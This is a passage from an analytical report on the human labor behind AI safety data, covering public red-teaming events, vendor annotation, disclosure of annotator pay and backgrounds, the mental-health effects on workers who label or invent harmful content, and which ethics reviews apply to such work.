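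Public exercises can bring in people whom a company would not think to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run in late 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join the first, an online event with NIST, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make AI systems give harmful food advice, invent travel information or reveal the endings of films. The organizers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at a security conference, where participants attacked office software from four developers.

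The third exercise, with Singapore's media and technology regulator, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Recruiting people who know the local language is probably the best reason to hold such an event. An English-speaking team can translate its attacks, but may not notice that an answer contains a local slur or stereotype. Belonging to the targeted group seems to matter less than knowing the language, judging by the results of DeepMind's STAR project.

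Kennedy and colleagues give no success rates, so it is hard to tell how many new failures came from recruiting more widely. Open enrollment also doesn't produce a representative sample, since people still have to hear about the event and have time for it. A team can check whether wider recruitment was worth the effort by counting how many of the failures participants found had been missed by its own staff and software.

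## What can researchers and outsiders know about data bought from a vendor?

A team that buys data from a vendor may not know who produced it or how much those workers earned. The vendor recruits, trains and tests the workers, assigns the tasks, checks the results and pays the workers. The researchers send instructions and items to label, and receive the labels.

This saves a small team a lot of work, but the researchers may lose direct contact with the workers and the final say over who stays on the project. How much they lose depends on the arrangement. OpenAI found some of its InstructGPT contractors through Scale AI, but its researchers used their own test to select them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers also published details of the contractors' backgrounds. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that 53% were based in Southeast Asia and 17%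 in the United States, and that three quarters were under 35.

### Wages and backgrounds

Redwood, for example, did not know its contractors' hourly pay. The checklist at the end of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues has an item for the hourly wage and the total spent on workers. The team answered "No" because a third party had done the contracting. Using a third party explains the missing wage but not the missing total, since the team presumably knew what it had paid.

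The price a team pays a vendor is a poor guide to what the contractors earn. At Mercor, about two thirds of revenue went to contractors in the first half of 2026. At that share, a contractor would get about $40 of the $60 an hour a team pays, but the figure is an average across all of the company's projects, and the share on any one project could be very different. If the vendor pays by the task, the hourly wage also depends on how fast people work, which the client may not know.

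*SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Korea Telecom hired crowdworkers through a data company to help build a Korean safety dataset of 17,278 risky prompts and 35,615 answers. The data company set the workers' pay and recorded their characteristics, but did not have to share that information with the researchers. Han and colleagues considered this acceptable because they had written detailed guidelines to stop workers' backgrounds from affecting the data.

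An answer to a harmful request had to contain a refusal and a reason for it, each worth one point. If it had both, up to two optional elements, such as a warning or some general information, could raise the score to 4. It is reasonable to argue that this scoring doesn't depend on the scorers' politics, because two people who count the same elements should reach the same score.

This argument is weaker for the prompts, which crowdworkers helped to write. The categories include politics, religion, gender and military service, and people with different backgrounds may think of different questions. The effect could be small, since in DeepMind's STAR project, members of a targeted group were no better than outsiders at getting a chatbot to demean that group. But checking whether the crowdworkers' backgrounds affected SURE would require knowing what those backgrounds were.

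### What would another team need to repeat the work?

The best test of a dataset is whether another team gets matching results when it collects new labels in the same way. The table lists the records that team would need, with a reason for each from the projects described so far.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Instructions, with every revision | Labels from different weeks may follow different rules |
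| Recruitment and backgrounds | Mechanical Turk and Prolific gave answers of very different quality |
| Entry tests and gold items | A strict test also turns away many accurate workers |
| Pay, including bonuses | Pay per task encouraged some workers to reuse templates |
| Interface | A missing button changes the possible answers |
| Dates | Nobody could ask ChatGPT for help before late 2022 |
| Model versions | Redwood changed the classifier under attack partway through two of its rounds |
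| Raw labels, with an ID for each annotator | A few people may have done most of the work |
| Rules for settling disagreement | The same labels can give different final datasets |

InstructGPT shows why revisions to labeling guidelines matter. Its annotators prioritized helpfulness when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. Those two rules could produce opposite labels for a request that invites a harmful answer. OpenAI's guidelines also changed during the project, and the paper links to the final version. Another team that used only that version might fail to reproduce the earlier labels and wrongly blame its own annotators.

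Vendors often use their own software, so a screenshot of the researchers' labeling page may not show what the workers saw. Redwood's paper includes a screenshot of its labeling page, but Surge AI's workers used their company's own interface, and the annotators of the random test set did not have the "Unsure" button shown in the screenshot. Anyone who copied that page would give workers a slightly different task.

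Redwood published its rules for settling disagreements over labels. If no staff member had labeled a disputed training snippet, Redwood used the most common label, or the more injurious one in a tie. Such rules affect the results. In the final test, Redwood sent the disputed attacks, roughly 10% of the total, to an auditor. Labeling them all injurious would have made the share labeled injurious about ten percentage points higher than labeling them all safe.

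Raw labels matter because a vendor's headcount can be very misleading. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the labels that each annotator produced, then

effective number of annotators = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

The effective number of workers is the number of equally active people who would produce the same concentration of work. Redwood had more than 100 labelers, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Even if those 25 all did the same amount, the effective number would be only about 28. For Anthropic's 324 red-teamers, it is at most about 77.

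This calculation requires an ID for each annotator. The IDs also make it possible to estimate each person's accuracy with Dawid and Skene's method, or to remove one person's labels later, for example if the vendor dismisses a contractor for using AI. The IDs can be random numbers, so the client never has to learn anyone's name.

Redwood's project meets more of the criteria on this list than most projects do. The team published its adversarial examples, its final classifiers, its story generator and a demonstration of the rewriting tool. Another team could attack the same classifiers and compare its times with Redwood's, but it could not match Redwood's pay, which probably affects how hard people try.

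### What developers disclose now

Developers used to publish much more about their annotators. Chalkidis searched the public documents on six families of models from five companies for answers to ten questions, including how each company hired and trained its annotators, how it chose the prompts and how much data it collected. For InstructGPT, he found the number of contractors, their backgrounds, where OpenAI found them, how it tested them and what guidelines it gave them. For GPT-4 and later models, he found no further information about the annotators.

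Anthropic also disclosed less over time. Its 2022 paper on helpfulness and harmlessness named the marketplaces it used, described the workers' backgrounds and showed the instructions. For Claude 3, Anthropic wrote only that it uses several "data work platforms", which find and manage the workers. For Gemini, Google wrote that it considers diversity of age, gender and ethnicity in "certain" data projects and follows published good practice. Chalkidis found no information on how much preference data Google had collected.

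Companies may have innocent reasons for some of these omissions. OpenAI's GPT-4 report referred readers to the InstructGPT paper for the method, and companies now generate more of their training data with models. But the InstructGPT paper describes 40 contractors, which makes it a poor guide to projects that can include more than ten thousand. Chalkidis read only public documents, so his survey cannot show what records the companies keep.

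Developers publish system cards with their models, mainly to describe the models' abilities, risks and safety tests. These cards now contain very little about outside workers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 card, which lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the data sources. ConductAtlas reproduces a passage from the later Claude Opus 4.8 card, in which Anthropic promises to work only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and says its contracts with them contain standards for workers' wellness. The passage doesn't give wages or name the platforms. The newsletter *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* lists the training data and methods for Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed.

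A datasheet can be far more useful, because it describes one dataset instead of a whole model. In it, the dataset's makers answer standard questions about how and why they collected the data. Anthropic published one for its 2022 dataset of red-team attacks, and the accompanying paper also gives the workers' pay and the results of a demographic survey. Nothing comparable seems to exist for the preference data used to train today's most popular chatbots.

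*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each discloses. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquires its data, including whether it discloses the five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions for producing that data, and the pay, location and protections of the people who produced it.

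| Company | Points for data acquisition, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 12 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 |
| Writer | 7 |
| Google, Meta | 4 each |
| Anthropic | 3 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 2 each |
| OpenAI | 1 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 |

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records OpenAI's instructions and its treatment of workers as "Not disclosed", so OpenAI got no points for either. Under the index's rules, a company that uses a vendor is still supposed to disclose the instructions it gives that vendor.

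A company can get a high score without making all the facts public. Wan and colleagues also gave a point to a company that said it did not have the information and named the party that did. They generally did the same when a contract forbade disclosure, as long as the company was clear about the contract. By that standard, Redwood could have earned a point for pay by naming the third party, and readers still would not have known what anyone was paid. The questions cover only the largest sources of data for one main model, so even a report with a perfect score could omit a small safety dataset.

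Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This surely exaggerates the decline in openness, because 55 of the questions were new, only nine stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made several of them stricter. A better sign of declining interest is that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The 2025 scores are for models from early to mid-2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, and companies may have changed their practices since.

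Outsiders know little about the attacks on these models either. Only four of the 13 companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only IBM gave enough code and prompts for others to repeat the tests. Five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to assess risks.

New laws have not yet filled these gaps. California's AB 2013 requires developers to describe the sources and owners of their training data, but Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to take the law seriously. The European Union requires a public summary of training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* calls this summary the best chance of a glimpse of the data for now, despite "significant shortcomings" in the official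 template.

### What leaked guidelines have revealed

Some of what outsiders know comes from workers who broke rules against talking to the press. The contractors who told Cox about their work on OpenAI's models spoke anonymously for that reason.

According to the internal documents that Cox obtained, some contractors review the work of others, a step that none of the public reports mention. These reviewers are not allowed to use AI, Grammarly, or translation software. This could affect the data, because reviewers who are not native English speakers have to judge and explain subtle points of English without help. Contractors also ask one another for advice in Slack channels, often about whether an example looks AI-written. An unwritten standard may develop there that another team could not copy from the official guidelines.

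According to the leak, raters also had to watch for answers that were sycophantic or made ChatGPT seem human. Outsiders can learn from this what OpenAI was worried about, but not how a rater should decide a close case, how often raters agreed or what happened to the labels of people who were dismissed. They also can't tell from a few documents and interviews whether other projects work the same way.

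Leaks like this show how hard it is to keep guidelines secret when thousands of people need to read them. Vendors rely heavily on nondisclosure agreements, which did not prevent this leak. Amazon checks for these agreements, along with cybersecurity, before it recommends vendors to its cloud customers. Contractors also handle material much more sensitive than guidelines. The ChatGPT conversations that raters read can contain personal information, so a security failure at a vendor could expose users as well as a client's plans. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) also reports workers' complaints about how Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks them.

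### When a large client leaves

Vendors depend on a few very large clients, and a small research team can suffer when one of those clients leaves. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 companies for data work. Amazon alone seems to use 18. These figures come from public sources and are probably too low, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to say which annotation companies they used. A large developer can therefore switch vendors fairly easily, but a vendor may get as much as 48% of its revenue from a single client.

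In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google, Meta's competitor in AI, quickly decided to cut ties with the vendor, reportedly because Meta might learn about Google's strategy, priorities and data. Google had provided about $150 million of Scale AI's revenue, roughly a fifth of the total. Other clients also left. A month later, Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale AI told Silva that it remained independent and that there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to its workers' earnings or opportunities. Losing a fifth of its revenue would be an obvious reason for a company to cut jobs, but the timing doesn't prove that the clients' departures caused these cuts.

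OpenAI and Google may not have cut ties with Scale AI completely. When Scale laid off more employees in December 2026, they came from a team that reportedly still had both companies among its customers. Meta's purchase was unusually large, but at least nine other data companies have also taken investment from one or more of the five technology companies that Silva studied.

In 2024, Google ended a contract that provided about 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen's workers had been training the model now called Gemini. About a year earlier, some of them had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 employees, but Silva could not find out how many contractors lost work.

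Workers can lose their income overnight if a client cancels a project. The data can also become less consistent, because the people who leave have learned how to handle cases that the written guidelines don't settle. Their replacements may apply the same guidelines more strictly, which would make the model seem less safe than before.

A research team has little power to prevent this. If Google's $150 million was a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, the total was about $750 million, and a team spending $100,000 would have provided about 0.01% of it. But a team can prepare by downloading its raw labels every week and keeping its own copies of the guidelines and the workers' interface.

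A research team can also keep a few hundred items for each new group of annotators to label. Suppose the old and new groups label the same 200 answers and disagree about 30 of them. If the new group is stricter in about half of the 30, the disagreements are probably noise. If it is stricter in 22, the chance of a split this lopsided is below 2% when neither group is really stricter. The team should then not combine the two sets of labels without a correction.

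### What could vendors and developers safely disclose?

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A collection of successful attacks can help people misuse models, including models the workers never attacked. In Gray Swan's 2026 competition, attacks that had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. A developer that publishes attacks on its model could therefore harm its competitors' users as well as its own.

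Companies also worry seriously about competitors, because detailed guidelines reveal what a company wants its next model to do better. This is apparently the kind of information Google did not want Meta to see. Vendors have to hide gold items while a project is running, or workers could look up the answers.

But these reasons don't justify hiding everything. Developers could publish the average wage of the people who tested a chatbot, the number of annotators, their countries and how often they agreed. This information wouldn't help anyone attack the chatbot, and a client's competitors would learn little from it. Developers could also publish most instructions for safety work, after removing working attacks and anything about unreleased products. They could publish the gold items when the work is over.

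Wan and colleagues found that companies can be more open about security than they sometimes suggest. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, but both describe how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn a point in the paper's scoring. IBM earned full marks for data acquisition, which shows that a company can answer every question on that subject and stay in business. However, IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may demand such information before they buy.

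Publishing the attacks themselves requires more care. A developer could wait until they no longer work on any widely used model, but someone would have to test this, because old attacks can succeed again with small changes. Until then, the developer could let a few outside researchers examine the attacks under an agreement not to publish them. The researchers could check whether the successes were real and whether a handful of people produced most of them, then publish only those findings.

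Publishing raw labels can compromise annotators' privacy. In a group of 40 annotators, there may be only one woman over 60 with a medical degree, and anyone who knows her could find her answers on sex or religion. Researchers can reduce this risk by using broad categories or by publishing the labels separately from the survey of backgrounds. But if the two are separate, outsiders can't test whether people from different backgrounds labeled the same items differently, so a trusted researcher may need access to the combined data.

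A small team has the best chance of getting any of this information from a vendor if it asks before signing a contract. It should ask for raw labels with anonymous IDs, pay ranges, the countries where people worked, a record of every change to the instructions, and permission to publish all of these. If the vendor refuses, the team can at least name the vendor and list what the vendor withheld.

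## What does producing harmful content do to workers, and what protects them?

Annotators who label harmful content read what a person or a model has already written. Red-teamers have to invent harmful requests, often while playing someone who wants the answer, and they succeed when the model gives it. Both jobs can upset people, but they may need different protections. Letting workers skip disturbing material, for instance, may help red-teamers less than annotators, because red-teamers have to think of the material before they can skip it.

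Researchers know far more about the effects of reading harmful content than of producing it, mainly from studies of content moderators, who decide which posts to remove from social media. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, note that there is still little research on red-teamers' mental health.

### Labeling descriptions of abuse for OpenAI

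In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of texts to Sama, a vendor with an office in Nairobi. It wanted the texts labeled to train a toxic content classifier, and it later built that classifier into ChatGPT. About three dozen workers were split into teams covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some of the texts described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

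For the TIME magazine investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) interviewed four of these workers and read hundreds of pages of documents, including payslips. All four said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read about, and said that reading such texts all week left him disturbed by Friday.

The companies disputed parts of this account.

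| | What Perrigo reported | What the companies replied |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250, according to three workers | 70, according to Sama |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74, according to Sama |
| Counseling | Unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time, according to Sama |
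| Responsibility | – | OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and left pay and mental health care to Sama |

How much abuse each person read depends on how many texts they labeled. The texts ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 300, someone who labeled 200 a day would have read 60,000 words a day, about the length of a short novel, while someone who labeled 70 would have read 21,000. Sama presumably had records that showed how many texts each person labeled, and a client could have asked for them.

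OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between 11% and 16%. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. Junior workers had a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of roughly $70 because the material was explicit. The bonus was a large part of their income, which gave them a strong reason to keep reading the material.

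Sama canceled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI's instructions for a separate image-collection project had mentioned illegal content, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. The workers said their managers also blamed bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. The cancellation ended the workers' exposure to the texts but also reduced their income, since most moved to projects without the bonus and others lost their jobs. One recalled telling Sama that the work was how they provided for their families.

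Perrigo reports four anonymous interviews and no clinical assessments, so we can't tell how many of the three dozen workers suffered lasting harm. But the case does show how little a client may know about working conditions. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and see a counselor individually, and that Sama would limit their exposure. A team that relies on a vendor for these protections should at least ask how many texts people label per shift, how many people have refused work, and how many counseling sessions have taken place.

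### Anthropic's precautions and its survey

Anthropic started its red-teaming project in the same month and planned for these risks from the beginning. Ganguli and colleagues first interviewed people who had dealt with worker safety at large technology companies. They then warned attackers about what they might see and encouraged them to stay within their own risk tolerance. They also suggested taking breaks, limiting time on the task and alternating it with less harmful work.

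Other workers read and rated the finished conversations. Anthropic considered reviewing riskier than attacking, probably because reviewers couldn't choose the subject. It gave the job only to Upwork workers it knew fairly well, and paid them at least $20 an hour. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, and they could get support from the researchers and one another in the shared Slack channel. The experts had advised paying for time because quotas add stress. Anthropic did this for reviewers, but still paid its Mechanical Turk attackers per set of conversations.

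The researchers also asked reviewers to rate how strongly the work gave them each of ten feelings, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Fifteen people gave 49 responses. "Attentive" (1.73) and "active" (1.33) had the highest averages. "Upset" averaged 0.31, and "ashamed", "nervous", "afraid" and "hostile" were lower still. Some reviewers added that the tasks were fun.

These answers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the work was harmless. The survey was optional, and people who disliked the work may have ignored it or already left. If one in five reviewers found the work upsetting, but those reviewers were half as likely to respond as the others, only about 11% of respondents would be people who found it upsetting. The researchers who sent the survey also managed the work, so a reviewer who hoped for more tasks might have hesitated to complain, even though the responses were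 de-identified.

Averages can also hide serious distress. The 49 ratings for "upset" add up to about 15 points, which could come from 15 mild ratings of 1, or from three ratings of 4 and one of 3. The same person could respond several times, so a few frequent respondents who felt good may have had a large influence on the averages. Without earlier ratings or a comparison group, the survey also can't show whether the preview or the Slack channel helped.

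It also covered only the reviewing. Ganguli and colleagues write that red-team members, who invented the attacks, enjoyed their task, but seem to have had only informal feedback from them.

### Attacking a chatbot about one's own group

Kim and colleagues measured how red-teaming affects people who are the target of a stereotype. Their participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans consider inferior to those from prestigious universities in the capital. Of 117 people who expressed interest, the researchers excluded seven with possible signs of trauma and selected 20 who had felt hurt or uncomfortable because of the stereotype.

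Participants each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to demean people like them. They made 82 attacks in total and judged 52 successful. They answered the same psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stigmatized | Rose | 0.71 |
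| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

The effect size is

d = average change / standard deviation of the changes

If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 1.08 means that about 86% of people end the session more distressed than they began. The fall in regard for their own group is much less certain because it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and with six measures there is about a one in four chance that at least one would reach significance by luck.

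The interviews suggest that playing a part causes its own distress. One participant felt both hurt by the answers and proud of having produced them. Another felt guilty about inventing stories of discrimination. Some were relieved when an attack failed, because the chatbot had defended them. But one man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed, since he had repeatedly tried to make the chatbot call him inferior. Reading his conversations would not have revealed this shame, because the chatbot behaved well in them.

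Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and most were willing to take part again. People can like this work and still feel worse after it, so cheerful comments like those Anthropic received don't rule out harm.

The experiment had no comparison group that only read the chatbot's answers, so it can't separate the effect of inventing attacks from that of seeing insults. Kim and colleagues did not measure distress again later, although they offered free counseling for a week and nobody reported lasting problems. They also excluded people with signs of trauma, which probably made the average effect smaller, and chose people who had been hurt by the stereotype, which probably made it larger.

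DeepMind's STAR project also had people attack models about their own groups, and these people succeeded no more often than outsiders did. Kim and colleagues' participants believed their experience helped them ask better questions, but no outsiders attempted the same task. A team that asks people to do this should therefore have a reason other than expecting more successful attacks, such as needing someone who can recognize a subtle insult.

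### Who ends up with the worst material?

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming, including company employees, university researchers and two outsourced red-teamers. They recruited participants through social networks and personal referrals. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One of the outsourced red-teamers said that people had to look after their own mental health.

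A woman at a technology company said that men who found checking AI-generated pornography distressing changed jobs or left, and that managers replaced them with women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Another organization's whole red team was four part-time interns. These are individual accounts, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so they can't show how common such practices are. But they are a good reason to ask who takes over when a worker is allowed to stop.

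Workers in richer countries may also find it hard to refuse such work. AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns the median wage for 29 hours and waits another three without pay averages about $13.60 an hour.

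The survey's organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. Many respondents also did ordinary work such as rating search results. The survey is better evidence of how little bargaining power some workers have than of the effects of harmful content.

That content also turns up in projects that have little to do with safety. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that contractors who rate images for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot see a large number of sexual requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), a contractor sees a real user's request, the photo the user uploaded and two edited versions, then chooses the better edit. Some requests sexualized women in the photos, and contractors also saw content that promoted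 anorexia. "I recoiled," one contractor wrote on an internal message board. According to *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* (Endicott, 2026), contractors were shown explicit material without warning.

At least hundreds of people review Copilot's images, and Microsoft did not hire them as moderators, as The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images* points out. Instead of removing an abusive image, as a moderator can, they have to decide which image better gives the user what he asked for. They don't write the requests, but they have to judge the results from the user's point of view. Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its terms describe, which doesn't address the contractors' distress. Any team that collects preference labels on real users' requests should expect some similar material.

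### Which protections have researchers tested?

Nobody seems to have tested a protection for red-teamers by comparing people who had it with people who did not. Kim and colleagues used several precautions at once, including a psychologist who watched for signs of distress, and say they did not separate the effects of each. Distress still rose, but it might have risen more without the precautions.

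**Warnings.** For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual, hour-long design sessions with 15 people who create crowdsourced tasks, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of online marketplaces, showing them mock-ups of warnings and filters. The workers wanted specific warnings and a real choice about whether to continue. The task creators worried that too much detail would put workers off, although a warning is supposed to put off people who would rather not see the material.

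The sessions show what people want from a warning, but not whether it reduces distress. Qian and colleagues say it is unclear how well existing warnings on crowdwork marketplaces work. They also cite research on social media in which some warnings seemed to make people more anxious, especially people with past trauma. A team should still give a warning, because workers can't properly agree to a task without knowing what it involves.

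**Free choice and opting out** have no measured effect either, though they make sense if workers can afford to use them. Anthropic's reviewers earned an hourly wage, so skipping a conversation probably cost them little. A crowdworker paid per task may lose money each time she looks for another one, and a worker at Sama who left the project lost her bonus. Free choice also affects which subjects the data covers. Terrorism and child abuse were rare in the attacks Anthropic collected, so a team that needs to test those subjects may have to find people who volunteer for them.

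**Exposure limits and rotation.** Kim and colleagues limited the task to 45 minutes, but it evidently still upset people. They did not try shorter or longer sessions, so their study does not show what limit would be sensible. Rotation gives each person a rest, but the total amount of harmful material stays the same unless the team also collects less of it. If managers rotate only the people who complain, the others will get more of that material.

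An offer of counseling is poor evidence that workers are protected. At Sama, the company and its workers disagreed about whether people could actually use the counseling it offered. AFP (2025) reported that Kenyan data labelers were still campaigning for breaks and psychological support in October 2025. OpenAI said it had strict rules for its subcontractors on workplace safety and fair pay. Such rules don't show whether workers recover, and neither does the number of counseling sessions offered.

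Fair pay is worthwhile in its own right, and higher pay may make it easier for workers to take a break or get treatment. But a bonus for explicit material, like Sama's, mainly rewards people for accepting more of it. A decent wage that stays the same when someone changes tasks would avoid that incentive. Nobody compared the health of workers who received the bonus with that of similar workers who did not.

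Evidence from content moderation is stronger on the harm than on the remedies. Kim and colleagues cite research that found trauma symptoms among moderators of child sexual abuse material at levels comparable to those of emergency workers. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) describes interviews by the labor rights group Equidem with 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, some of whom reported trauma or substance dependency. These workers included both moderators and data labelers, so the interviews can't show how much of the harm came from AI work. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, also reports severe harm among people who handle such material, and says nondisclosure agreements keep them from reporting it.

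Annotators who read or watch the same kind of material all day, as Sama's workers did, probably suffer similar harm. The findings are harder to apply to red-teamers, who usually work with text and can often choose their subjects, but also have to produce the harmful content themselves. Showing moderators images in grayscale is one protection with measured benefits. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which this eased the burden without making judgements worse, whereas too much blurring made it harder to assess risks. Grayscale could help people who rate images, but not those who have to write abusive messages.

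A team could test some protections without much extra expense. Redwood had contractors attack a different classifier each day, in random order. A team could vary the length of sessions or the detail of warnings in the same way, and ask everyone about their distress before and after. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, it would need roughly

n = 8 / d²

people who each try both versions. An effect of 0.5 would take about 32 people, while a team with 15 contractors could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.73 or more. Comparing two separate groups would take about 128 people for the smaller effect.

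Daily comparisons would miss harm that builds up over weeks, such as the visions the worker at Sama described. To catch it, a team would have to contact workers again months after the project, including those who had quit, and have someone who doesn't assign their work collect the answers.

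## Which ethics reviews and laws cover this work?

A US university team that surveys its red-teamers about distress may need an ethics board's approval for the survey but not for the red-teaming, even though the red-teaming is more likely to upset someone. This is because the main US test for review depends on whom the researchers are studying. The dangers of a job fall mostly under labor law, which protects employees much better than it protects contractors and crowdworkers.

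### Who counts as a human subject?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. Most belong to universities and hospitals. IRBs check whether researchers have kept risks as low as they reasonably can, whether the expected benefits justify the remaining risks, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. They can demand changes or refuse permission.

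The Common Rule, the US regulation behind these boards, defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher studies using either information about the person obtained by interacting with them or private information that identifies them. The rule applies only if the project is also research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge.

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argue in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that whether crowdworkers are human subjects depends on whether the information they give researchers is about them. Crowdworkers often provide information about other things.

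Labeling text is the simplest case. *Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of social media posts, with labels for the people and topics in each post and scores for how the post's author regards them. The scores describe the posts, so by this test the annotators are probably not human subjects, even though their guidelines had to cover dehumanizing language.

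The answer changes when researchers study the annotators' own opinions. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed had some participants talk about their experience before rating posts, to see whether this changed their ratings. The participants were clearly human subjects in the ordinary sense, although they did much the same work as any annotator who marks posts as harmful.

A red-teamer's attacks provide information about the chatbot, but if she also fills in a wellbeing survey, her answers provide information about her. If the researchers publish those answers as a finding about red-teaming, she is a human subject for that part of the project. If they only use the answers to decide who needs a break, the survey may not count as research. The rule therefore gives a team a small incentive not to study its workers' health, or at least not to publish what it learns.

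Research on human subjects doesn't always need a full ethics review. The Common Rule exempts many surveys, along with behavioral experiments that are brief, harmless and unlikely to offend or embarrass anyone. A short wellbeing survey would often qualify. Kim and colleagues asked people to make a chatbot demean their own group. A US university would find it hard to fit a similar experiment into the behavioral exemption.

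Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team could collect labels from workers, study only the chatbot, and publish the labels with anonymous IDs. A second team could then use the labels to study the workers' attitudes. Neither project would fit the definition, because the first team didn't study the workers and the second never interacted with them or learned who they were. The definition would have applied to a single team that did both. Anonymous IDs are still worth publishing, but a team can tell its workers beforehand that others may use the labels to study them.

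### Risks beyond pay

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that language researchers discussed crowdworkers' wages but neglected other risks, such as psychological harm, exposure of private information, and recruiting vulnerable people without knowing it. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned an IRB. They recommend judging each task by the principles of the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the US rules: respect for people, a good balance of benefits over harms, and fairness in who bears the burden.

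The analysis by Kaushik and colleagues suggests that many of the papers that didn't mention an IRB may not have needed one, because their workers only labeled text. Risk alone doesn't make someone a research subject either. A builder who repairs a laboratory's roof faces more danger than most annotators, but he isn't a research subject. Kaushik and colleagues therefore advise IRBs not to treat every crowdworker as a human subject automatically, and they advise researchers to consult their IRB early.

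That reading of the rule is correct, but it is less satisfying as a way to protect people. The builder usually has an employer, safety inspections and insurance if he falls, while a crowdworker who reads descriptions of abuse may have none of these. Shmueli and colleagues are therefore right that researchers should assess the risks even when no board requires it.

Company laboratories often do not have to seek ethics board review. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and many universities choose to apply it more widely. It usually does not cover privately funded research at a company or nonprofit. Maryland is an exception because its law extends the federal rules to all research on human subjects in the state.

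Some companies set up a review anyway. Glaese and colleagues report that an independent ethics committee at DeepMind reviewed the design of the Sparrow study, including pay, and that participants gave informed consent. Such a committee can catch the same problems as an IRB, but outsiders have little way of knowing how often it rejects a study.

### What conferences ask

Conference rules also apply to company researchers whom the Common Rule does not cover. In its 2022 checklist, NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where Redwood published its injury project, asked authors for the workers' instructions and pay. It also asked whether they had described "any potential participant risks", with links to IRB approvals if applicable.

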